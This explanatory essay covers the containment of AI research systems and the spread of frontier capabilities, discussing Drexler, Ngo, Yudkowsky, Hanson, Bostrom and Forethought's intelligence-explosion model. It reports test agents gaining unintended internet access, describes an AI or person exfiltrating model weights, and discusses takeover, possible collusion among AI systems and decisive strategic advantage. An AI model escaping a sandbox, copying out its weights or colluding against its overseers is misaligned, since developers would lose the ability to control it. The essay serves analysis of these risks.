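# Containing AI research systems and the spread of capable AI

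## What containment and diffusion mean, and where the question comes from

Containment means keeping an AI system, or its level of capability, within limits that its developer has set. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first had it to other developers and users. The two subjects are now linked because AI companies use AI systems to build AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines this practice, called AI research automation, as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from suggesting a hypothesis to handling a whole project with teams of artificial researchers. A system that does this work needs access to code, computers and sometimes other models, so its developer cannot simply isolate it. The better models that result may stay with the company that paid for them, or competitors may soon have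 models that are as good.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes building one in stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading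 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The weights this process produces are stored as files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards. Much of the argument over containment is about who holds those files.

In post-training, developers shape the raw model into something useful. They can train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives positive feedback for a good result and negative feedback for a bad one. The feedback may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check on whether the answer is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous skills such as breaking into computers. According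 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a problem, and less from making models larger.

The next stage is internal deployment, which outsiders rarely see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is already doing real work, often with fewer restrictions than the public version will have. Employees may use a "helpful-only" variant, which complies with any request, and the company may let the system read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs.

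The length of this period varies a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models may never reach the public. While a model is in internal use, its developer has an ability that outsiders cannot buy and may not know exists.

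If a developer releases a model, it does so in one of two ways. With a closed-weight model, customers send requests to machines that the developer controls, or that a cloud company runs on its behalf, and get answers back. They never hold the weights, and the developer can cut off their access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

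### Which parts of the work AI systems now do

Most of the systems that help with this work are agents. An AI agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding, that lets it pursue a goal over many steps by using tools. The model reads the task and writes a command. The scaffolding runs the command, perhaps in a code runner or a browser, and feeds the result back to the model, which writes the next command. This loop can continue for hours with little or no human involvement.

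Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI's share of the work differs greatly among these activities and is largest in writing code, which is part of designing experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues give a figure of 50 per cent of new code for Google. These are the companies' own counts, and they cover only code, not research as a whole. Someone still has to decide what the code is for, and Anthropic ranks choosing which problems deserve attention as its staff's most senior level of work.

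The evidence is thinner for the other activities. AI systems already draw charts and pick out patterns across experiments. They could also help monitor large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and step in when problems appear, but Chan and colleagues found limited data on how well that works. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases did better than human experts.

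AI systems generate some of the training data for new models, write much of the code, grade some of the outputs during post-training and help to test the result. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including for safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to verify such oversight. None of this amounts to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that this point might be near, but critics were not convinced, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

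### Two questions under one word

People who ask whether advanced AI "can be contained" may mean either of two things. System containment means keeping a particular AI system from reaching networks, data or machines that its operators did not give it access to. The main tool for this is the sandbox, a computing environment that isolates a program from outside systems to keep its mistakes inside. Capability containment means keeping a level of AI ability within one developer or a small group. The tools for this include secrecy, security around the model's weights and limits on who may use the model.

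System containment fails when an agent in a test gains a connection to the public internet that its developer did not intend it to have, as happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The agent's commands run in the sandbox, but its weights normally sit on separate servers, which send commands into the sandbox and receive the results. The agent may therefore damage other people's computers while every copy of the weights stays inside the company and competitors get no closer to building an equally capable agent.

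The reverse case is less dramatic and probably more common. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model, which the company had not released, solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the same standard in the same year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records. Google could do this with a model of its own. No sandbox had to fail and no file had to leave OpenAI for the ability to exist in two companies at once. (The case is narrow, since it puts the two models level in one kind of mathematics and leaves open how they compared elsewhere.)

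Both kinds of containment can also fail in a single event. Delaney and colleagues describe the exfiltration of weights, in which a person or an AI system makes an unauthorised copy and takes it outside. The developer loses all control of that copy, and whoever receives it can remove the safeguards and use the model to automate their own AI research. Exfiltration is the main link between the two questions, and it is why a developer that wants to keep an ability to itself needs strong security. Security is not enough, though, because rivals can develop the same ability through their own research, as Google did, or learn from the model's answers.

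That last route is distillation. A developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The teacher may be a closed-weight model working as its owner intended for a paying customer. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation alone cannot make a student better than the best existing models, because it needs a teacher that is already better than the student. But it can shorten the time followers need to catch up, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to keep a lead.

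Capability containment, unlike a sandbox breach, is a matter of degree. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and that only organisations Anthropic has verified and some enterprise customers may use it. Anthropic has sold the model's general capabilities widely while restricting access to the most dangerous ones.

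### How the question arose

Earlier writing on AI safety had little need for this distinction. It often imagined a single machine, far more capable than any other, kept in a box while the humans outside tried to get useful answers from it without letting it out. If only one such machine exists, containing the system and containing its abilities are the same task.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected to the picture of an AI in a box with humans outside. He circulated his argument as a series of documents between late 2016 and 2018, partly in reply to ideas in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published the collection as a report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Under the heading "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", he called this picture "an idealization"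 because the world's total AI capacity would greatly exceed that of any single system. But he did not regard wide diffusion as certain. In the next part of the report, he allowed that steeply accelerating progress, if it came from proprietary tools, could open wide gaps between competing groups and leave strong capabilities with one leader.

When Drexler wrote, automating AI research mostly meant using programs that searched for better network designs within limits people had defined. He expected such tools to gradually take over more of the work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers as "increasingly relying" on their own highly capable models for internal engineering and research. Researchers could now begin to check Drexler's forecast about the shape of a future industry.

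### Who is at the frontier

In late 2026 several companies were releasing frontier models within days of one another. According to TecAdmin, which takes its dates from the companies' announcements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major proprietary models from these three companies and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, seven of them from Meta. In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, also with closed weights, in November.

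Release dates show who is competing but are weak evidence of how close the race is. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the leading companies, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI and gives their models the same score. But in Anthropic's own published results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of automation, by 53.9 per cent to 51.4, although Anthropic's model leads on others. At the very least, no company was so far ahead that its rivals were no longer worth comparing.

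The main open-weight developers form a second group, in which several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are prominent. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, names DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash as the best value among open-weight models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator, lists a commercial coding model that the American company Cognition made by applying reinforcement learning to Moonshot's open weights, which spared Cognition the most expensive stage of making a model. Amazon has also released an open-weight model, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026). The 2026 Singapore Consensus places open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

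### The points in dispute

Researchers and developers disagree about whether sandboxes can contain an AI system that is skilled at finding software flaws. They also disagree about whether automating research favours one leader, since the company with the best model also has the best help in building the next one. Other disagreements concern how fast other developers catch up and whether the delay gives anyone time to use a lead. Those who expect many peer-level systems, meaning different AI systems of roughly equal ability, disagree about whether these systems would improve safety by checking one another or would fail together and even collude.

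## The view that advanced AI will not be confined in one place

Drexler's claim that competitive AI capabilities "will not be boxed" is about where those capabilities come from and how much of them can be concentrated in one place. It would hold even if a company isolated a dangerous system perfectly, provided the rest of the world had more AI capacity than that system.

Drexler starts by picturing AI as a collection of services. In a 2018 talk he described a service as a task that a system completes in bounded time with bounded resources. His model case is translation, in which a system takes in text and returns it in another language. The system might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry, because that improves its translations, but it has no plans of its own. Some other services, such as self-driving cars, are agents. He thinks that enough services, including one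 that develops new services, could do everything people expected from a single general machine. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

### The argument, premise by premise

Drexler expects very advanced abilities to come from the gradual automation of research, and that automation is under way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies.

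It is less clear whether automating research would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in general. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that it would not be enough. This objection does little to weaken Drexler's conclusion, because if automated research stalls, the leading company is less likely to get far ahead of the others.

The next premise is that this research goes on in many places and with many tools. In 2019, Drexler pointed out that the field had separate technologies for vision, speech, translation and network design, and he found it hard to imagine one general-purpose system containing a world-class research process. This is much less convincing now that a single language model translates, writes code and analyses experiments. In the same passage, he also said that competing would require large-scale computing, which favours a few rich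 companies.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, forecasts that the effective workforce of each major American lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems take on the work. If that happens, several companies will be automating research at the same time. Advanced AI would then not be confined to a single machine, but research capacity would still be much less widespread than Drexler's phrase "distributed widely" implies.

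Drexler then infers that any particular AI system will sit among others of similar ability, and that their combined ability will exceed its own. This is because an AI architecture is software, which developers can train and run any number of times, on different data and for different purposes, so one system can soon exist in many versions.

Drexler's reasoning does not require the other versions to belong to someone else. One company could train a hundred different systems, check each against the rest and share none of them. His inference counts against the idea of a single machine found in earlier writing, but it does not rule out capability containment.

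His last premise is that the power to create many capable systems brings both dangers and ways of managing them. People will be able to build AI that is radically unsafe or that serves abhorrent ends. He counts the reckless construction of a power-seeking agent among these "bad-actor" risks. But developers will also be able to make AI systems compete and look for faults in one another's work, and he thinks they can do this without the systems colluding. In the talk, Drexler said that an AI takeover was worth worrying about but was not the dominant concern, and that what scared him was a growth of capabilities that bad actors could use. One of his examples was somebody releasing a hacking system on the world's computers.

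### Improvement without a self-improving machine

If a single machine could rewrite itself into something far more capable, the first company to build one might soon control most of the world's AI capability. Drexler therefore needs a different account of how AI speeds up its own progress, which he gives in section 10 of the 2019 report.

A developer builds a new AI system from existing components and training methods. The developer combines them, trains the result on data for the task, measures how well it performs and revises the design. AI tools can take over any of these steps. The programs that build new systems and look for better training methods are themselves products of earlier research, so improvements to either feed back into the whole process. Progress per hour of human effort could keep rising with no obvious limit, even though no program modifies itself. People move from doing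 the technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler illustrates this with the automation of gradient calculations. Training a neural network requires gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Researchers once worked these out by hand for each new type of model. When software such as Theano automated the job, many more people could do deep learning, and they went on to build better tools. Drexler writes that removing one such bottleneck makes a modest difference, but that removing all of them would be revolutionary.

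He adds that a system that could improve itself would have to be good at developing AI before it was good at, say, seizing power. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research, with the parts open to inspection, and would have no practical reason to confine it to one opaque machine.

All this makes it hard to find a single object to confine. It is a weaker reason to expect the parts to have many owners, because a company can keep a research process with a thousand components as private as a process with one. If one company removed all the bottlenecks and kept its methods secret, the improvement would be distributed only within that company.

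### How large a lead would be enough

The premise that the rest of the world has more capacity than any one party can be tested with simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer has a share *s* of the world's AI compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI systems, and gets *k* times as much useful work from each chip as everybody else does. Its capacity is *s* × *k*, and everybody else's is 1 − *s*. The developer holds most of the total when

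*s* × *k* > 1 − *s*, or equivalently *k* > (1 − *s*) / *s*.

With 20 per cent of the compute, it needs to be more than four times as efficient as the rest.

| Developer's share of compute | Efficiency advantage needed for a majority | Share of total capacity if twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18% |
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 46% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 67% |

A fourfold advantage may seem enormous or modest, depending on how fast the field moves. Suppose everyone else reaches the leader's present efficiency after a fixed delay, and efficiency grows by a constant factor each year. With a one-year delay, the leader at 20 per cent gets its fourfold advantage if efficiency quadruples annually. With a six-month delay, efficiency has to rise 16-fold a year, and with a three-month delay, 256-fold. So if the delay is short, Drexler's premise holds up very well under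 steady progress but much less well under explosive progress.

The threshold is higher still for a single confined system, which was Drexler's subject, because a developer does not put all its chips behind one system. If it uses three-quarters of them for the system in the box and runs the rest just as efficiently outside, the advantage it needs at a 20 per cent share rises from four to eight. If it uses half or less, no advantage is enough, because its other systems at least match the one in the box. Drexler's claim that a box will not hold most of the world's AI is therefore well supported. It is more doubtful that no single company will hold most of it.

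Adding up capacity in this way also assumes that many weak systems can replace one strong one, which is sometimes false. If the leading model finds a software flaw that no number of weaker models would find, its advantage at that task is unlimited, and the table does not show it. The sum also treats "everybody else" as though they worked together, which rival companies and governments mostly do not.

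Drexler himself conceded that fast, proprietary progress could concentrate ability in one leader, which amounts to saying that *k* might become very large. He goes further in Section 34, where he expects continued automation to increase the advantages of private tools, integrated systems and corporate resources even if progress does not accelerate steeply.

He also thinks concentration might make central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among organisations could make them depend on one another and reveal more of what they do. His account of automated research fits both arrangements, so we cannot use it to predict which one to expect. The confident heading of section 33 therefore needs a further assumption, that no developer's efficiency runs far ahead of the rest for long. Models of accelerating research are attempts to estimate whether that could happen.

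### Dominance and prepared defences

Drexler argues in section 31 that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of ability when they consider a very capable system that escapes or whose owner uses it against everyone else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes "superpowers" in hacking, strategy, persuasion and other fields. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that only needs to be enormous by present standards. A superintelligent hacker would have a supercapability, but it might have no superpower if its targets had superintelligent defenders.

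Bostrom's condition is demanding because it is the inequality above with a wider margin, applied to one field at a time and to human as well as machine abilities. Drexler observed in his talk that taking over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, probably on the first attempt, despite surveillance and AI whose strength the attacker does not know. He thought that an intelligent system would advise against it. This is a fair argument about conquest but a weaker one about damage, since a system can do a great deal of harm without being able to take over.

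In Section 32, Drexler also proposes preparing defences before dangerous agents exist, by using very advanced AI to simulate contests between designers of attacks and designers of defences. The simulations would give the attackers qualitative advantages and the defenders far greater resources. Governments or others would then deploy the defences that held up, along with enough surveillance to put an upper limit on what any untrusted party could physically do. He notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. He calls the proposal an abstract sketch, and it does not say who would run the surveillance or who would agree to be watched.

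The plan needs a period in which very advanced AI services exist and dangerous agents do not. That period could be very short, because somebody could make an agent almost at once by connecting a planning service to a service that carries out plans. Anyone who hoped to act before the defences were ready would have a strong reason to do so. Drexler expected a delay because he thought self-modifying general agents would require conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. He undercuts this argument in the same report, where he writes that advanced services would lower the barriers to building such agents and that somebody will probably build them unless actively prevented. Today's agents, which are language models run in a loop with some tools, fall well short of the agents Drexler had in mind, but turning language models into agents took no conceptual breakthrough.

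Section 32 is also hard to reconcile with section 33. Defences that can restrain anybody require defenders with far more resources than any attacker, but according to section 33, ability will be spread widely. Both can be true only if most of those who hold advanced AI pool their efforts, which would have to be achieved politically because it does not follow from the technology.

### Whether unified agents would win

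The fullest early criticism was *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019), by a researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler for several months. Ngo agreed with much of the forecast. He thought that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything better than a human. His main objection is that there is a trade-off in how powerful to make each service, since a very powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, meaning one system that uses all its abilities to pursue a goal.

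He argued that some work does not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and which changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services also need the same faculties, combining those services in one system may be more efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining.

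Ngo also pointed to end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final results and let training determine its internal organisation. Systems trained this way were already outperforming those whose parts people had designed. He thought this was because we do not understand good cognitive structures well enough to specify them.

Drexler partly answered this in his talk by asking what the reward would be for a system trained in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. In the 2019 report, he adds that a unified agent would need all the same skills as a set of services, and some way to coordinate them. Combining the skills in one system hides this complexity without reducing it.

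Both sides may be right at different times. When data and computing are scarce, a system made of separate parts usually does better. With enough of both, a system trained end to end tends to overtake it on the tasks it was trained for. Systems of separate parts would then do the hardest jobs at any given time, and single models would take over those jobs later. In an example that Drexler's report uses to make a different point, translation programs built on explicit representations of grammar and meaning fell short of their promise, and neural networks overtook them.

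Ngo also imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with a consolidated system instructed to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Yet in the talk Drexler expected leaders to keep strategic choices for themselves, because they would not want to give up power and because strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to choose among options. That seems plausible for a head of state, but less so for an executive whose shareholders can decide who makes those choices.

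Even if every service is safely limited, something has to combine them. Ngo worries that an "overseer" able to do this for any task would need broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans, and so would resemble the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler replies most fully in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that looks back over two years of his writing. It compares AI systems to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon. In his account, several models propose rival plans and criticise one another's proposals. People choose a plan with advice from other systems, and specialised systems then carry out the pieces within fixed budgets while others monitor the results. No part has to oversee everything. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would reply this way, and said that the real disagreement would then be about whether such an arrangement could compete. Drexler's comparison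 shows that the arrangement can work, but not that it would beat a rival who skipped the reviews.

Most of these objections concern how AI is organised and have little bearing on how many people have it. Three companies could each own a unified agent without any one of them confining the others. But Ngo also predicts that unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services, because they would be more efficient internally and work harder at improving themselves. If he is right about that, the first company to build one will have found a way to raise *k*.

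### What Drexler claims now

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but in 2023 he acknowledged that large language models, a single general technology, were providing many of those services. He also granted that language models might have made general agents more directly accessible than he had thought, and that somebody would probably develop such agents. He still saw no good reason to prefer one powerful agent to an equally capable organisation of limited ones, and he thought general models made specialisation easier because developers could adapt one model to many narrow roles.

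In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he claimed that events had borne out his view. He wrote that systems with several components had become dominant and that "agentic" products mostly organised work on particular tasks. This is a reasonable description of many current products, but it supports his fourth premise less than it seems to, because ten agents running on the same model form a system with many components and very little diversity.

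Drexler has more recently given more attention to what states should do about advanced AI in *AI Prospects*, a series of essays under way by June 2024. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (May 2025), he argued that pursuing global dominance is risky because experts disagree even about present capabilities and some research is secret. In the *Framework* essay, he writes that no actor can have "justified confidence in winning an AI race".

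This is easier to defend than the 2019 claim, because it requires only that the leader cannot be sure it has more capacity than the rest of the world, not that it actually has less. But the same secrecy means nobody else can be sure that no leader has pulled far ahead, and anyone who relies on the world's combined AI capacity for protection has to take its size partly on trust.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also gives a leader a reason not to try. If AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, taking a bigger share would matter less than making sure that the growth happened. Suppose a state has half of today's resources and values each doubling of them equally. The growth is worth about ten doublings, while raising its share from 50 to 90 per cent is worth less than one. If a failed bid for the larger share would leave the state with only what it has today, the bid makes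 sense only when the chance of failure is below about 8 per cent. Drexler admits that abundance does not solve the problem of security. A state that fears what its rival would do with the other half may not value resources this way.

Concentration remains the least developed part of the view. An EA Forum summary of the sympathetic commentary *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists the future of economic concentration among the questions Drexler leaves underexplored. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he discusses in a footnote the idea that today's spread of AI research and applications will collapse into a single, wilful system. He thinks strenuous and intelligent efforts now oppose that outcome and judges them "probably adequate". In 2019 he had found it hard even to imagine such an outcome.

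## The view that one developer could pull far ahead

Drexler conceded that fast, proprietary progress could leave strong capabilities with one leader. Other writers think automating AI research is likely to have this result. Their argument, which is much older than today's language models, is that a developer whose AI systems improve AI can use each gain to reach the next one sooner, and can keep the gains to itself.

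### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky had co-founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of machine intelligence, and Hanson is an economist. Both expected machines to overtake people eventually, but they disagreed about whether the gains would stay inside one project or spread through an economy of many projects.

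Yudkowsky's case rested on recursion. People have improved their knowledge and tools for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, credit him with defining an intelligence explosion as a process in which effort spent on improving cognition raises the return on further effort.

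Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average, but grows exponentially if each sets off slightly more than one. A project that crossed the equivalent threshold a little before its rivals could soon be too far ahead for them to catch up. He also doubted that AI projects would trade much with each other, because skills would be hard to transfer between systems with different internal designs.

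Hanson drew on economic history, in which farming and industry each began in a few places and sped up growth enormously. Neighbours copied the methods or bought the products, and no small group ended up owning the world. He expected progress in AI to come from many modest innovations and a large stock of accumulated knowledge. A project that did not share its work would have to produce all of this alone, and he expected it to lose to projects that shared.

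Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that other people wrote, and developers build them with methods that rival companies often published, which is closer to Hanson's picture. But one general design now does many different jobs, as Yudkowsky expected.

Automating research may reduce one kind of knowledge leak that Hanson's argument relies on. Knowledge spreads between companies partly because researchers change jobs, but an AI system doing research for one company can't leave to work for another. Chan and colleagues warn that if developers need far fewer researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them may decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities. With fewer researchers, fewer people would also know how the best models work and be able to take that knowledge elsewhere.

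### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the outcome that worried Yudkowsky a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its technology and other advantages are enough for it to achieve complete world domination.

In Bostrom's account, whether one developer can pull far ahead depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts for decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. In earlier races for important technologies, the runner-up often succeeded within a few months or years of the leader. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States. The outcome is therefore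 hardest to predict for takeoffs that last months or a few years, which is also the range that people in AI companies now talk about.

The atomic bomb is a precedent for a lead that did not end in domination. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom thought a superintelligent agent would be less likely to hold back, because some of what restrains governments, such as internal disagreement and uncertainty about the result, might not apply to it. A company whose staff direct very capable AI is somewhere between a government and such an agent.

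A decisive advantage is also different from holding most of the world's AI capacity. A leader with less than half of that capacity could still win if the others were unprepared or unwilling to act together, and even a majority might not be enough against nuclear-armed states.

### Concentrated and distributed takeoff

Ngo, an early critic of Drexler, later suggested replacing the argument over fast and slow takeoffs with a spectrum from concentrated takeoffs, within one organisation in one country, to distributed ones, involving many organisations and countries. This describes the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky more directly, since a fast takeoff could still happen in many places at once.

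The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* replies that Ngo's terms cover development, services and control, which can vary separately. A few companies may do all the development while many others run the models as a service. Even if a few companies also provide the services, millions of users may control what the models do. The essay found clear signs that development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that services were too, but judged that control was still fairly widely spread.

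A reader objected that these form a chain, because whoever owns the models and the machines can cut everyone else off during a takeoff. The essay's author replied that Amazon could in principle take back the servers it rents out, but it depends on the customers who rent them. This answer works well for an ordinary business but less well for a company with automated researchers, which may find that it can earn more by using its chips to improve its next model than to serve customers. It would then lose its main reason to leave control with its users.

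### A model of accelerating software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, models the feedback loop mathematically. It assumes that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so that only software improves. Software here includes training methods, network designs, data and scaffolding. Better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, or better ones, and these improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort.

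In the model, one number, *r*, represents the balance between these forces. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done in the field doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers have improved by an equivalent amount.

For software to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). It follows that each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the artificial workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so it gets through the work twice as fast:

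time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time and progress is exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress fizzles out. This threshold is equivalent to the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy.

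The artificial workforce could be very large from the start. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and expects the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years. The copies may be inefficient at first. If each needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. At recent rates of improvement, this inefficiency would not last long.

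### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months, close to Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, and a rival follows the same path six months behind.

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.8 months | 8.1 months |
| Third doubling | 3.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Fourth doubling | 3.0 months | 14.6 months |
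| Gap when the leader completes its first doubling | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |
| Gap when the leader completes its fourth doubling | about 1.8 doublings | about 0.4 doublings |

The rival stays six months behind in both columns, but the amount the leader can do in six months changes. At *r* = 1.5, the leader's software goes from twice as good as the rival's to about three and a half times as good. At *r* = 0.7, the advantage shrinks until the leader's software is about a third better.

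A developer with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute needs more than a fourfold advantage in efficiency to have more capacity than everybody else combined. If everybody else is as efficient as this rival, the leader reaches that point after about 19 months at *r* = 1.5 and never reaches it at *r* = 0.7.

The same calculation can include Hanson's leaks. To keep the gap at one doubling when *r* is 1.5, the rival has to halve its delay, from six months to three, by the time the leader finishes its fourth doubling. It could do this by copying, hiring or distilling, or by coming up with a better idea. It must then keep halving the delay, because the leader's doublings keep getting shorter.

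All this assumes that the loop starts gently, and the case for concentration is much stronger if it starts with a jump. Forethought speculates that full automation could cut the doubling time to about a month. At *r* = 1.5, each later doubling would take less time than the one before, and all of them together would take less than five months, however many there were. The leader would therefore reach whatever physical limits exist before a rival six months behind had automated its research.

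Even at *r* = 0.7, where progress fizzles, the leader would complete almost four doublings before the rival began, making its software about 14 times as good. The advantage would stay above fourfold for most of the first year. With a low *r* the lead will eventually shrink, but a company might be able to use it before then.

The size of the jump would depend on how gradually automation arrives. Forethought expects AI to automate most research tasks before it automates all of them, and notes that once AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the rest. Much of the acceleration would then come before full automation. A rival six months behind would have most of the same tools, so the leader would gain less by finishing first.

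The explosion in this model also has to end, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of those must be the best. Once the leader nears that limit, a rival on the same path catches up six months later. A lead in software alone is therefore temporary in this model. To make it permanent, the leader has to use it while it lasts to gain chips, money, military power or a way of stopping the rival.

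### Is *r* above 1?

Forethought estimates *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software doubled twice in the time that cumulative research took to double once, *r* would be 2. Its best guess is roughly 1 to 4. It lowers this range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed compute, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of chips was growing.

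That is a wide range. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 30 per cent less time. The threshold of 1 is the midpoint in ratio terms. Forethought concludes that an explosion is plausible, which seems right, but these figures give little reason to expect one.

The inputs are uncertain too. Forethought cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval alone can change *r* by a factor of nearly three. The cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months, but this partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses six months, roughly midway between the two figures. It has to measure research effort by the number of researchers, which gives similar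 weight to a student's first project and the invention of a new architecture.

A reader discussing Forethought's follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, complained that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess. The reader worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence, but did not object to crude estimates in themselves.

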